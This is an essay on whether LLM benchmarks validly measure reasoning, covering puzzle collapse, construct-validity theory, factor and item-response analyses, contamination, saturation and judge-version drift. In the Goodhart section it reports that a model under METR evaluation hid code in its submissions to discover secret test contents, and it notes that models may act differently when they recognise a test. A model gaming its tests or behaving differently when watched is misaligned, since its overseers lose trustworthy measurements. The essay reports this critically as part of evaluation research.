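The objection about output limits applies only to the largest Towers of Hanoi. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit, but the solution for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds it. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed everything above 12 disks. Lawsen acknowledges that most models' accuracy had already collapsed before nine disks, and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. In someone else's replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

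Stopping early might explain some of the shorter traces, but it can't explain the wrong moves, because a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40.

Occasional errors on single moves could explain more of the collapse. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it will finish the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never. Its accuracy on whole puzzles would collapse as disks were added, even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same.

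A constant error rate doesn't quite explain these results, though. At one error in about 40 moves, Claude would have failed more than half of its attempts at five disks, but it solved nearly all of them. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Each move is apparently less reliable in larger puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token sampling caused the collapse by having R1 always pick the most likely token. R1 still collapsed, which rules out random sampling as the main cause, though a model can make mistakes without any randomness. The point of collapse was also unstable. In Blocks World, R1 collapsed at four blocks without random sampling and at 30 with it, so we can hardly treat either number as the limit of its reasoning.

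Lawsen's objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but it applies only to River Crossing with six or more pairs. Those puzzles have no solution when the boat holds three people, so a model that recognised this would still have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have dropped those sizes. But the models mostly failed from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves, so neither impossibility nor length can explain why the failures began there. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models depend on having seen similar examples, which is close to what critics mean by pattern matching.

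Lawsen points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a solution of any length. This affects how we compare Blocks World with the other puzzles, but not the other puzzles themselves.

His most interesting test asked models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of the list of moves. Several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable figures. Shojaee and colleagues object to tools in general, because a student who uses software to do an integral hasn't shown that she understands integration. The objection doesn't fully apply here, since the models had to write the program themselves. But programs for this puzzle are so common that a model could have memorised one.

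The two experiments suggest that these models could state the method but not carry it out at length, a gap like the one between defining a concept and using it. Whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on what people would do, and Shojaee and colleagues had no human comparison group. Most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would probably make a mistake somewhere when writing out 1,023 moves without disks to look at, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't reason. People would be less likely to fail at 11 moves.

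All the models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Models may not generally write shorter traces near failure, since those in Berdoz and colleagues' grid-puzzle tests kept writing more.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

For added clauses, the most useful next step would be an audit by people who haven't seen the models' answers. One group could judge whether each clause matters, and another could solve the questions with and without it. If people also lose 30 points, the clauses mislead people as well as models. If nearly everyone ignores a clause and models still act on it, the fault is in the models. Researchers should compare how far accuracy falls for people and for models, because the two may start from different levels.

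The questions should also come in pairs. In one version, five of Oliver's kiwis are small, and in the other, five are rotten and he throws them away. A model that reads carefully will subtract only the rotten ones. Without the second version, a model could do well by ignoring every extra clause, and developers could easily train one to do so.

Researchers could test the role of memory by writing new questions after a model's training has ended and altering them in the same way. If the model was relying on memory of the older questions, altering the new ones should lower its score little or not at all. An equal drop would suggest that the cause is the alteration itself, or a weakness unrelated to having seen the question before.

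People and models need the same tools for the puzzles, so either both may use notes and write programs, or both must list the moves unaided. Changing a rule, such as by forbidding direct moves between two of the pegs, would make it harder for a model to recall a program from its training text. If the model writes a correct program for the new rule but makes mistakes in the list of moves, it has the method and executes it badly. If it can't write the program either, but people who know the original puzzle can, it probably had only the solution to the original.

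## What would show that an indicator measures what it claims

Even if researchers agree on why a model failed a particular question, they need a reason to think that the test as a whole measures reasoning rather than reading, memory or skill at taking tests. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Their three main theories require different evidence, and an indicator can satisfy one and fail another.

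### A network, an argument or a cause

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the hardest case in validating a test, where there is nothing to check the test against. An airline can compare pilots' test scores with their later flying records, but nobody can observe reasoning ability directly and compare it with a score. They proposed defining a construct, such as reasoning ability, by its relations to other things. Together, these relations form a "nomological network" (a network of laws).

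A small network for reasoning might include the claims that good reasoners do well on syllogisms, tend to have good working memory, and are no more emotionally intelligent than other people. If scores on a new reasoning test relate to measures of these other abilities as predicted, that supports both the test and the theory. If they don't, the test, the theory, or both are wrong.

Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, thought that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from a score, not to the test. Suppose a company wants to let a model fill in tax forms because it did well on a reasoning test. The company is assuming that the model would do equally well on similar questions, that models with high scores make fewer mistakes on tax forms, and that the remaining mistakes are tolerable. Each assumption needs its own evidence. Messick also thought that judging validity includes considering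 the ethical consequences of using the score.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. A thermometer on a sunny wall fails this standard as a measure of air temperature, because direct sunlight raises its reading. On this view, correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but they aren't what makes it valid.

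Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's theory suits language models best. The causal theory requires reasoning to exist inside the model and produce its answers, but interpretability researchers have mostly found mechanisms for much narrower things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben thinks it would be too strict to conclude from this that benchmarks don't measure capabilities, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. He objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend a conclusion about reasoning without explaining what reasoning is. Kane accepted that conclusions about abstract constructs usually need the support of a nomological network.

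Freiesleben wants researchers to write down the network before they write any test items. He would start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human abilities that groups narrow tasks under broad abilities, and those under one general factor. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the task scores into ability scores, and check whether the abilities correlate as the theory predicts. This is easier with models than with people, because researchers can give the same model hundreds of tests if they can pay to run them.

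A model might score very high on reasoning but very low on working memory, although the two should go together according to the theory. Either a benchmark is bad or a theory of human abilities doesn't apply to language models, and we can't tell which from the correlations. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible for now, but if researchers always blame the benchmark, they will never find out whether the theory is wrong.

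The best reply is Borsboom's, which Freiesleben quotes, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." If larger models do better at everything, then tests of reasoning, memory and vocabulary will all correlate, as the theory predicts, even if none of them measures much besides size. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would also produce correlations, so checking them is at least necessary. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a test that passes every check in the network and still measures the wrong thing.

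The causal standard is also easier to meet than he suggests, at least for narrow skills. Nanda and colleagues found the circuit that their small neural network used for addition, and when they removed it, the network could no longer add. Psychologists can't run this kind of test on pupils. Nobody has come close to doing it for reasoning in a large model, so a network of correlations may be the best evidence available there.

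Followers of Messick and Kane can point out that many decisions don't need a theory of the construct. A company choosing between two models for its help desk needs evidence that the score predicts complaints and costs, whether or not the score measures "understanding". But a researcher who says that a model understands is making a claim about the construct, and has to explain what "understanding" means.

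### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Most benchmark makers stop before choosing a theory. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something that researchers disagree about, such as harmlessness. Only about four in ten papers therefore offered a widely accepted definition.

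Reusing old questions was common, with 42.6% of the benchmarks taking data from existing ones. A later passage gives 38.2% for reuse, but in the results that figure refers to human exams and other existing sources. Old questions keep features that suited their original purpose. The American mathematics competition AIME bans calculators, for example, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score on AIME problems therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

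Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Just over half (53.4%) presented some evidence that their benchmark was valid, but the reviewers counted modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks were realistic. Some papers compared their results with those of similar benchmarks (35.2%) or with people's results (32.4%).

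These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, where practice may be better or worse.

### Two constructs and two methods

Comparing a benchmark with a similar one can be misleading, because their results may agree even if they don't measure the same ability. If both are multiple-choice, a model that is good at eliminating options will do well on both. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to detect this problem. Researchers measure at least two constructs, using the same two or more methods for each, and examine all the correlations together.

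In an invented example, researchers measure understanding and efficiency in a large group of models, using two methods for each. The first method is automatic counting, which scores understanding as the share of new problems a model gets right and efficiency as correct answers per 1,000 tokens. In the second, a language model reads the answers and grades them once for understanding and once for economy. This gives four measures and six correlations between pairs of them. The table shows one set of results that would support the measures and one that wouldn't.

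| Pair of measures | In common | Results that pass | Results that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding counted, understanding graded | Construct | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Efficiency counted, efficiency graded | Construct | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Understanding counted, efficiency counted | Method | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Understanding graded, efficiency graded | Method | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Understanding counted, efficiency graded | Neither | 0.20 | 0.25 |
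| Understanding graded, efficiency counted | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Campbell and Fiske would want two measures of the same construct to agree strongly even when their methods differ, as in the passing results (0.70 and 0.65). These measures should also agree more than measures of different constructs do. Sharing a method shouldn't make measures of different constructs agree much more than we would otherwise expect.

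The failing results break all three rules. The correlation of 0.75 is the most revealing result, because the same language model gave both grades. It may give fluent, confident answers higher grades for both understanding and economy. If the researchers had used only this grader, they might have concluded from the correlation that models which understand more also reason more efficiently.

A table can also fail because the constructs are related. If efficient reasoning depends on understanding, a high correlation between them may reflect that relationship rather than a flaw in the measures. Freiesleben argues that researchers need a theory to know what correlations to expect.

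### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

AI benchmarks rarely fit such a table, because their makers don't measure several constructs with a common set of methods. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to 56 existing benchmarks. The lead author is at the University of Michigan, and the other researchers include several at Stanford and some at Microsoft. The Italian site TecnoAndroid reported that the study is scheduled for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM).

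The researchers ran 53 models on up to 1,000 items from each of 56 benchmarks. Seventeen covered capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 covered safety, including bias and the refusal of harmful requests. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their makers claimed to measure. They then dropped eight, four because the best model barely beat the middling ones and four because of problems with answer formats. For each pair of the remaining 48, they correlated the models' rankings.

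They also compared their rankings with those from HELM, an older collection of results. The correlation averaged 0.74 across ten benchmarks. This check is weak because it involved only three models, and a correlation between two rankings of three models can take very few values.

Rankings on capability benchmarks agreed well with one another, but about as well across constructs as within them. Two reasoning benchmarks agreed no more closely than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Summarisation was the only exception. Safety benchmarks, by contrast, often disagreed even when they claimed to measure the same thing. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were around zero or negative.

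Desai and colleagues checked this using results on individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, first with one ability score per model and then with a separate score for each benchmark. If two benchmarks measure different things, separate scores should predict better. The table shows the average gain in AUROC from using separate scores, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

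| Benchmarks in the pair | Gain from separate scores |
| --- | --- |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separate scores are less useful for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. This weakens the case for reading a high reasoning score as evidence of reasoning in particular. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the analysis doesn't control for general ability. Reasoning and knowledge could be distinct and still rise together as developers improve their models. In people, too, reading and mathematics scores correlate at nearly 0.5.

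The bottom row is debatable evidence of discriminant validity, though Desai and colleagues treat it as a success. AI models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to over-refuse, meaning they turn down more harmless ones. The two scores therefore have a strong negative correlation, and a single tendency to refuse could explain both. A statistical model with one ability score can't represent a negative relation, so separate scores would predict better for that reason alone, unless the researchers reversed one set of scores first. Elsewhere in the paper, they count a strong negative correlation as a sign of similarity.

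Method had a large influence. A model's rank on BBQ's gender questions agreed better with its rank on BBQ's race questions than with its rank on another benchmark's gender questions. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared construct (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, a shared construct did not predict greater agreement. This resembles the invented 0.75 above. But the benchmarks don't pair every construct equally often with every format, so the two influences are hard to separate completely.

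BBQ is meant to measure social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model with poor reading comprehension. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, also points out in TecnoAndroid's report that a biased model that recognises the trick will choose the neutral answer and pass.

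The correlations support this criticism. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). The evidence against another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, is weaker because Desai and colleagues picked it after seeing a strong correlation with knowledge in their data, then tested the idea on the same data. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench clearly belonged with its own group, so the method doesn't classify every benchmark as reasoning.

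### What a latent factor can explain

Sorting benchmarks by their makers' claims has an obvious drawback, since the claims may be wrong. A latent factor model lets researchers estimate from the scores themselves how many constructs lie behind a set of tests. Its basic equation is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores, f is a shorter list of its levels on the hidden factors, and e is the part of the scores the factors don't explain, including the effects of flaws peculiar to one test. L is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each test is related to each factor.

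Suppose a single factor underlies three tests, with loadings of 0.9 for logic puzzles, 0.8 for algebra and 0.3 for spelling. If the scores are standardized, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Puzzles and algebra should correlate at 0.72, puzzles and spelling at 0.27, and algebra and spelling at 0.24. In practice, researchers observe the correlations and estimate the loadings from them, trying two factors if one can't reproduce the correlations.

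Factor analysis can show that five supposedly different tests contain only one source of variation, or that one test has little in common with the others, but it can't show what a factor is. The researcher names each factor by looking at the tests with high loadings on it, and a factor named "logic" may really be the ability to follow long instructions. With two or more factors, the solution isn't unique. For example, a pair of factors called "logic" and "language" can predict exactly the same correlations as a pair called "general ability" and "better at logic than language".

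A factor also describes differences between test-takers, not what happens inside any one of them. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a factor model makes sense only if the factor is real, but that even then its causal claims don't extend to individuals. To learn about individuals, researchers have to model how each one answers. So finding a reasoning factor across 4,000 language models wouldn't show that any of them contains a reasoning mechanism.

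### Separating ability from size

Language models, unlike human test-takers, have a known size that affects nearly everything they do. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns suspects that some published "abilities" mostly reflect model size. One earlier group found three factors in the results of 29 models, and the factor that explained the most variance had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac reduced a public leaderboard to 591 sufficiently different models and tried to fit the abilities in Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to the results. They couldn't get an acceptable fit and settled on a statistical model dominated by one general factor. This is a discouraging early result for Freiesleben's plan, although the leaderboard had too few kinds of test to evaluate the theory fairly.

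Kearns used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and their scores on 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard. The questions range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of objects as people swap them. The model Kearns proposes includes size (n, the number of weights) and measurement error at once:

x = L(w log n + r) + e

Each ability now has a part that depends on size, where w is the strength of that dependence, and a remainder r. Errors specific to one test still go into e.

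Kearns also transformed the scores, because accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line as models grow. Leaving out two scaling constants, the transformation is

transformed score = log((score − chance) ÷ (1 − score))

For a two-option question, where guessing gets 50%, an accuracy of 75% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 2.2. A small gain in accuracy raises the transformed score more near 100% than near 75%.

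With the ordinary scores and no size term, a single factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. With the scores changed and a size term added, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks like sarcasm and cause and effect, and the third on tracking changes over several steps. Kearns concludes that the single dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

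The thesis's results don't support that explanation. When Kearns transformed the scores but left size out, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before, so the transformation, not the size term, broke up the dominant factor. All three new factors still correlate with size. Two standard measures that weigh fit against complexity give the size term some support, but the model without it fits slightly better on measures of fit alone.

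In the other test, Kearns hid one kind of question at a time, estimated the abilities from the other 18 and used them to predict the best models' scores on the hidden one. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that ignores measurement error and 3.56 for model size alone. The new method did better on 12 of the 19 kinds of question, but its lead over the earlier method wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that lead comes from a single kind of question, on sequences of events in time.

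Many models on the leaderboard are also close variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac removed most of their models for that reason, but Kearns removed only those with missing results, so the 4,395 models carry less independent information than 4,395 unrelated models would. Modelling size and error together is still a good idea, and a factor model that omits size risks the confusion we would expect from Borsboom's objection.

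Kearns derived the factors from the data. Confirmatory analysis is stricter because researchers state beforehand which tests should depend on which factor, so the data can contradict their predictions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) applied it to more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They also estimated how much of the difference in rankings comes from noise in the testing.

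### Looking inside a benchmark

A benchmark's total can hide items that measure different things. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, looks for them one item at a time. It uses item response theory, but allows for more than one ability. In a common form of such a model with two abilities,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b))

The θs are a model's levels on the two abilities, b reflects the item's difficulty, and the a's show how much each ability matters for that item. Suppose a question from a safety benchmark has a₁ = 0.2 for safety, a₂ = 1.5 for reasoning and b = 1. A model with a safety level of 2 and a reasoning level of 0 has a 35% chance of getting it right, while a model with the levels reversed has an 88% chance. Success on this item therefore depends mainly on reasoning, even though the item comes from a safety benchmark.

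Ai2 fitted its model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety. Without giving the software the benchmarks' labels, the researchers found two main dimensions, which they named safety and general reasoning. The same two appeared each time they repeated the analysis.

Most benchmarks measured roughly what their makers intended, but BBQ, again, grouped with the reasoning benchmarks. Ai2, the earlier study of 29 models, and Desai and colleagues all found this using different sets of benchmarks and different statistics, which makes it one of the better-supported findings about any benchmark's validity. BBQ may still contain some information about bias, since a model that reads carefully can still fall back on a stereotype.

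Other benchmarks turned out to measure more than one thing. WildJailbreak combines harmful prompts with harmless ones that look suspicious. Scores on the harmful prompts correlated with safety, while scores on the harmless ones correlated with general reasoning. In HarmBench, scores on requests for phishing emails correlated with safety, but scores on requests for copyrighted song lyrics correlated with it much less. A developer who improved a model's score on either benchmark might not know what had improved.

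Two is a small number of dimensions, and the choice of benchmarks partly determines what they are. If we analyze ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, it isn't surprising to find a safety dimension and a reasoning dimension. The result can't show whether reasoning is separate from knowledge, or whether either amounts to understanding. To find a dimension for understanding, the analysis would need items that a model with understanding gets right and an equally knowledgeable model without it gets wrong.

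### Token efficiency under the same checks

All of these tools concern correctness, but researchers can ask the same questions about efficiency. E0, the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens, can support two claims. The first is that a model produced more correct answers per token on certain puzzles, which accurate counting is enough to establish. The second is that the model reasons more efficiently, which also requires the kind of evidence discussed above.

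The table applies the checks to this stronger claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) turns most of them into questions for a benchmark maker, such as whether olympiad problems cover everything relevant to reasoning. The other checks come from the review of 445 benchmarks and the three theories of validity.

| Check | Result for E0 | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear definition | Passed | The formula is exact and needs only two published figures |
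| Coverage of the construct | Failed | Kaiser and colleagues' benchmarks cover logic puzzles, deduction and school arithmetic |
| Statistical uncertainty | Passed | Kaiser and colleagues give intervals for the correlations, though wide ones |
| Agreement across benchmarks | Passed, weakly | The median correlation is 0.644, but two of the six intervals include zero |
| Agreement with other measures of efficiency | Failed | The correlation with correct answers per second is 0.90 on ProofWriter but 0.27 on GSM8K |
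| Distinctness from accuracy | Failed | On CogniLoad, E0 and accuracy rankings correlate at 0.63 |
| Same meaning for every model | Failed | Tokenizers and length limits change the score |
| Separate factor in a latent model | Never faced | No published analysis found |
| Prediction of efficiency in everyday work | Never faced | No published test found |
| Response to a deliberate change in wasted reasoning | Never faced | No published experiment found |
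| Argument for a particular use | Depends on the use | Sound for comparing token use at equal accuracy, poor for choosing a model outright |

Campbell and Fiske's test of distinctness requires E0 on one benchmark to correlate more strongly with E0 on another than with accuracy on the same benchmark. The two correlations are nearly equal, at 0.644 (14 models) and 0.63 (25 models). The 95% interval around the second runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8, so a larger study might find a clear gap. But part of the overlap between E0 and accuracy is there by construction, because accuracy is in the numerator of E0. Comparing only models with similar accuracy would largely remove this part.

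Running more benchmarks would mostly fix the narrow coverage, and a common tokenizer would remove one source of distortion between models. The disagreement with other measures is more serious because it is harder to fix, so anyone who uses E0 to decide what to buy should check it against the actual bill.

Prediction is probably the easiest of the missing checks. Zhou and colleagues tested their demand ratings on benchmarks kept out of the training data. Someone could test E0 in the same way by calculating it on puzzles, using it to forecast how many tokens each model needs per completed programming task or report, and seeing whether the forecast beats one based on mean length alone. If it doesn't, the ratio's added complexity isn't helping.

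Meeting Borsboom's standard requires an experiment. Researchers could take a model with public weights and make it repeat every third step of its reasoning, which adds a known amount of waste. E0 should fall by about that amount. They could then remove the same number of tokens from the traces in two ways, by cutting the repetitions or by cutting useful checks. A measure of efficient reasoning should rise after the first cut but not after the second.

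E0 would probably fail the second half of that experiment whenever the missing checks led to few additional wrong answers. The OckBench results suggest this, since GPT-5.5 had its highest E0 with reasoning switched off, when it got most of the problems wrong.

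## Can a fixed set of indicators stay valid as systems change?

Even if E0 passed all the missing checks, the evidence would still come from models of one period. Later models might have seen the puzzles during training, or their developers might have trained them to write less. A fixed set of indicators can fail in several ways as systems change, and each needs a different fix. Some researchers would rather measure how quickly a system learns something new, which should be harder to prepare for. The ARC grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, are a long-running attempt to do this, and their makers have already had to release two new versions.

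### When nearly every answer is right

A question that a model is almost certain to get right tells us very little about the model. In the simplest form of item response theory, the chance p of a right answer depends on the gap between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

How much we learn about θ from one answer depends on how steeply p rises with ability and on how noisy the answer is. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of the answer is also p(1 − p). Statisticians define an item's information as the squared slope divided by the variance:

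information = [p(1 − p)]² ÷ [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. The last column below shows how many items a test needs to match the precision of 43 items at 50% success.

| Chance of success | Information per item | Items needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.048 | 226 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 43 |
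| 90% | 0.09 | 119 |
| 98% | 0.02 | 548 |

Suppose a developer triples a model's odds of solving each of 43 problems. A model that started at 50% would rise to 75% and solve about 11 more problems on average, while one that started at 97% would rise to 99% and solve less than one more. The odds improve by the same factor in both cases, but the test would probably not detect the second improvement.

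In July 2025, the best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a set of 43 problems (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%). The sets differ because Epoch had corrected the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But even if half the original problems had been impossible to get right, removing them would only have raised 5% to 10%, so the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Astra's score is good evidence that it can solve these problems, but the tier can hardly distinguish Astra from a stronger model.

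Saturation can also make a trend look more certain than it is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). This left METR with too few failures to tell how much better the model was.

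### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Saturation makes a test less precise, but contamination makes its scores wrong. A model that has seen the answer to an item is more likely to get it right, even if it is no better at the ability the item is supposed to measure. New models train on newer text, so an old public test tends to become more contaminated each year.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which a model must fix a real software bug, and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024, but in February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other companies to do the same. *The Automated Understudy*, an article in the newsletter Notes from the Circus that quotes the announcement, reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem text, for certain tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could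 do so when given only a task's ID number.

Many of the items were also faulty. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote good fixes without having seen the original ones might therefore score no higher than about 84%, and the easiest way to exceed that would be to memorize what the tests accept. The two faults are worse in combination because the last few points on the leaderboard could reflect memory more than programming ability.

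Replacing a benchmark doesn't help much if nobody has audited the replacement. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July, when it estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. Leading models' scores on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken ones.

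### Training for the score

An indicator is useful as long as models score higher mostly because they have more of the property it is meant to measure. Once developers train for the score, they are likely to get whatever raises it most easily. This is the problem behind Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure stops being good when people target it.

E0 is especially easy to raise in this way because it goes up whenever mean length falls by a larger percentage than accuracy. Suppose a model solves 80% of its puzzles with a mean of 4,000 tokens each, which gives it an E0 of 0.20. Its developer then penalizes long answers during training. The model stops checking its work, accuracy drops to 76%, and the mean length drops to 2,000 tokens. E0 rises to 0.38, although the model now reasons a little worse. Even if brevity was a fair sign of good reasoning among models not trained to be brief,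 it wouldn't be one for this model.

In a podcast that Willison (2025) quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Llama 4 Maverick that could be near the top of the Arena leaderboard. The version Meta released was not tuned for the leaderboard and ranked lower.

A model can also exploit a test without anyone intending it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. Notes from the Circus reports three possible time horizons: 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. A test that relied on models not looking for such loopholes may have worked well with weaker models.

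Some models may also recognise that they are taking a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

### When the judge changes

Scoring can change even when the questions stay the same, because several indicators use a language model to rate or read material. GPT-4o rated the demands for the ability profiles, and OpenAI models extracted the claims for reasoning-flow efficiency. When a newer version replaces one of these models, a change in scores may come from the replacement rather than from the system under test.

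Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with three pairs of successive models. Each model scored the same machine-learning research proposals, 348 in all, of which 48 served as a fixed comparison set. The researchers describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z is a list of judgements about soundness, evidence and novelty, w is the weight on each, b is general leniency, and g converts the result to the marking scale. If only b changes, every proposal moves up or down but the order stays the same, so researchers can recalibrate. If w changes, some proposals swap places, and no conversion table can put them back. If g becomes flat, nearly everything gets the same mark.

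Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was on average only slightly stricter than Gemma 3 on the larger pool, but it was stricter by 0.80 on the weakest third of the proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals an identical score, although it wrote a different and relevant comment on each.

Zhang and Yang emphasise that 59% of Mistral's top-ranked proposals changed between versions. But about 45% changed even when the same version scored everything twice, so the old Mistral was already an unreliable judge. The change of version accounts for only about 14 of Mistral's 59 percentage points, compared with about 35 of Gemma's 39.

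The new Qwen and Gemma judges both separated sound proposals from flawed ones much better than their predecessors did. That helps anyone choosing proposals this year, but it means this year's scores can't be compared with last year's.

Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new judge with about 200 calls on the fixed set before relying on it. If more than half the scores are the same, or the judge barely separates good from bad, they would withhold it. If the ranking changes more between the old and new judges than it does when either one repeats its own scoring, they would rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the general level of the scores has moved, they would recalibrate. They set the thresholds after seeing some of the data, so two later pairs of judges provide a fairer test. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the check indicated recalibration, after which the two disagreed about whether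 a proposal passed in 19% of cases, down from 33%.

The rule may also be stricter than Zhang and Yang's own reading of the results. On the full pool, the ranking moved more than repeat scoring would explain for all three original pairs, including the Qwen pair, where they describe the change as mainly one of leniency.

### Measuring how a system learns

Chollet objects that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task by adding data, without improving its ability to generalise. This objection applies to any fixed test of a known task. He imagines a program that stores every game situation it has met with a good move for each, and in a new situation copies the move from the nearest stored one. With enough data, it could play any video game well. But its ability to generalise would remain as poor as it was at the start, because the rule for finding the nearest situation never changes.

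His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a restricted game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet concluded that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless that task is to learn many new tasks. His formula multiplies skill by generalisation difficulty and divides by priors plus experience. The last three terms are each a share of the length of the shortest program that performs well enough. Priors are the share that the system's starting state already accounts for. Experience is the share covered by new, relevant information during practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share that remains to be written, given the starting state and the shortest program that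 performs perfectly during practice.

In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill, so an ordinary benchmark would give them equal marks. Their score on this measure is skill times difficulty, divided by the sum of priors and experience. System A has priors of 0.2, experience of 0.3 and a difficulty of 0.6, so its score is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2 times its skill. System B had most of the solution built in, with priors of 0.7, experience of 0.2 and a difficulty of 0.2, so its score is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22 times its skill.

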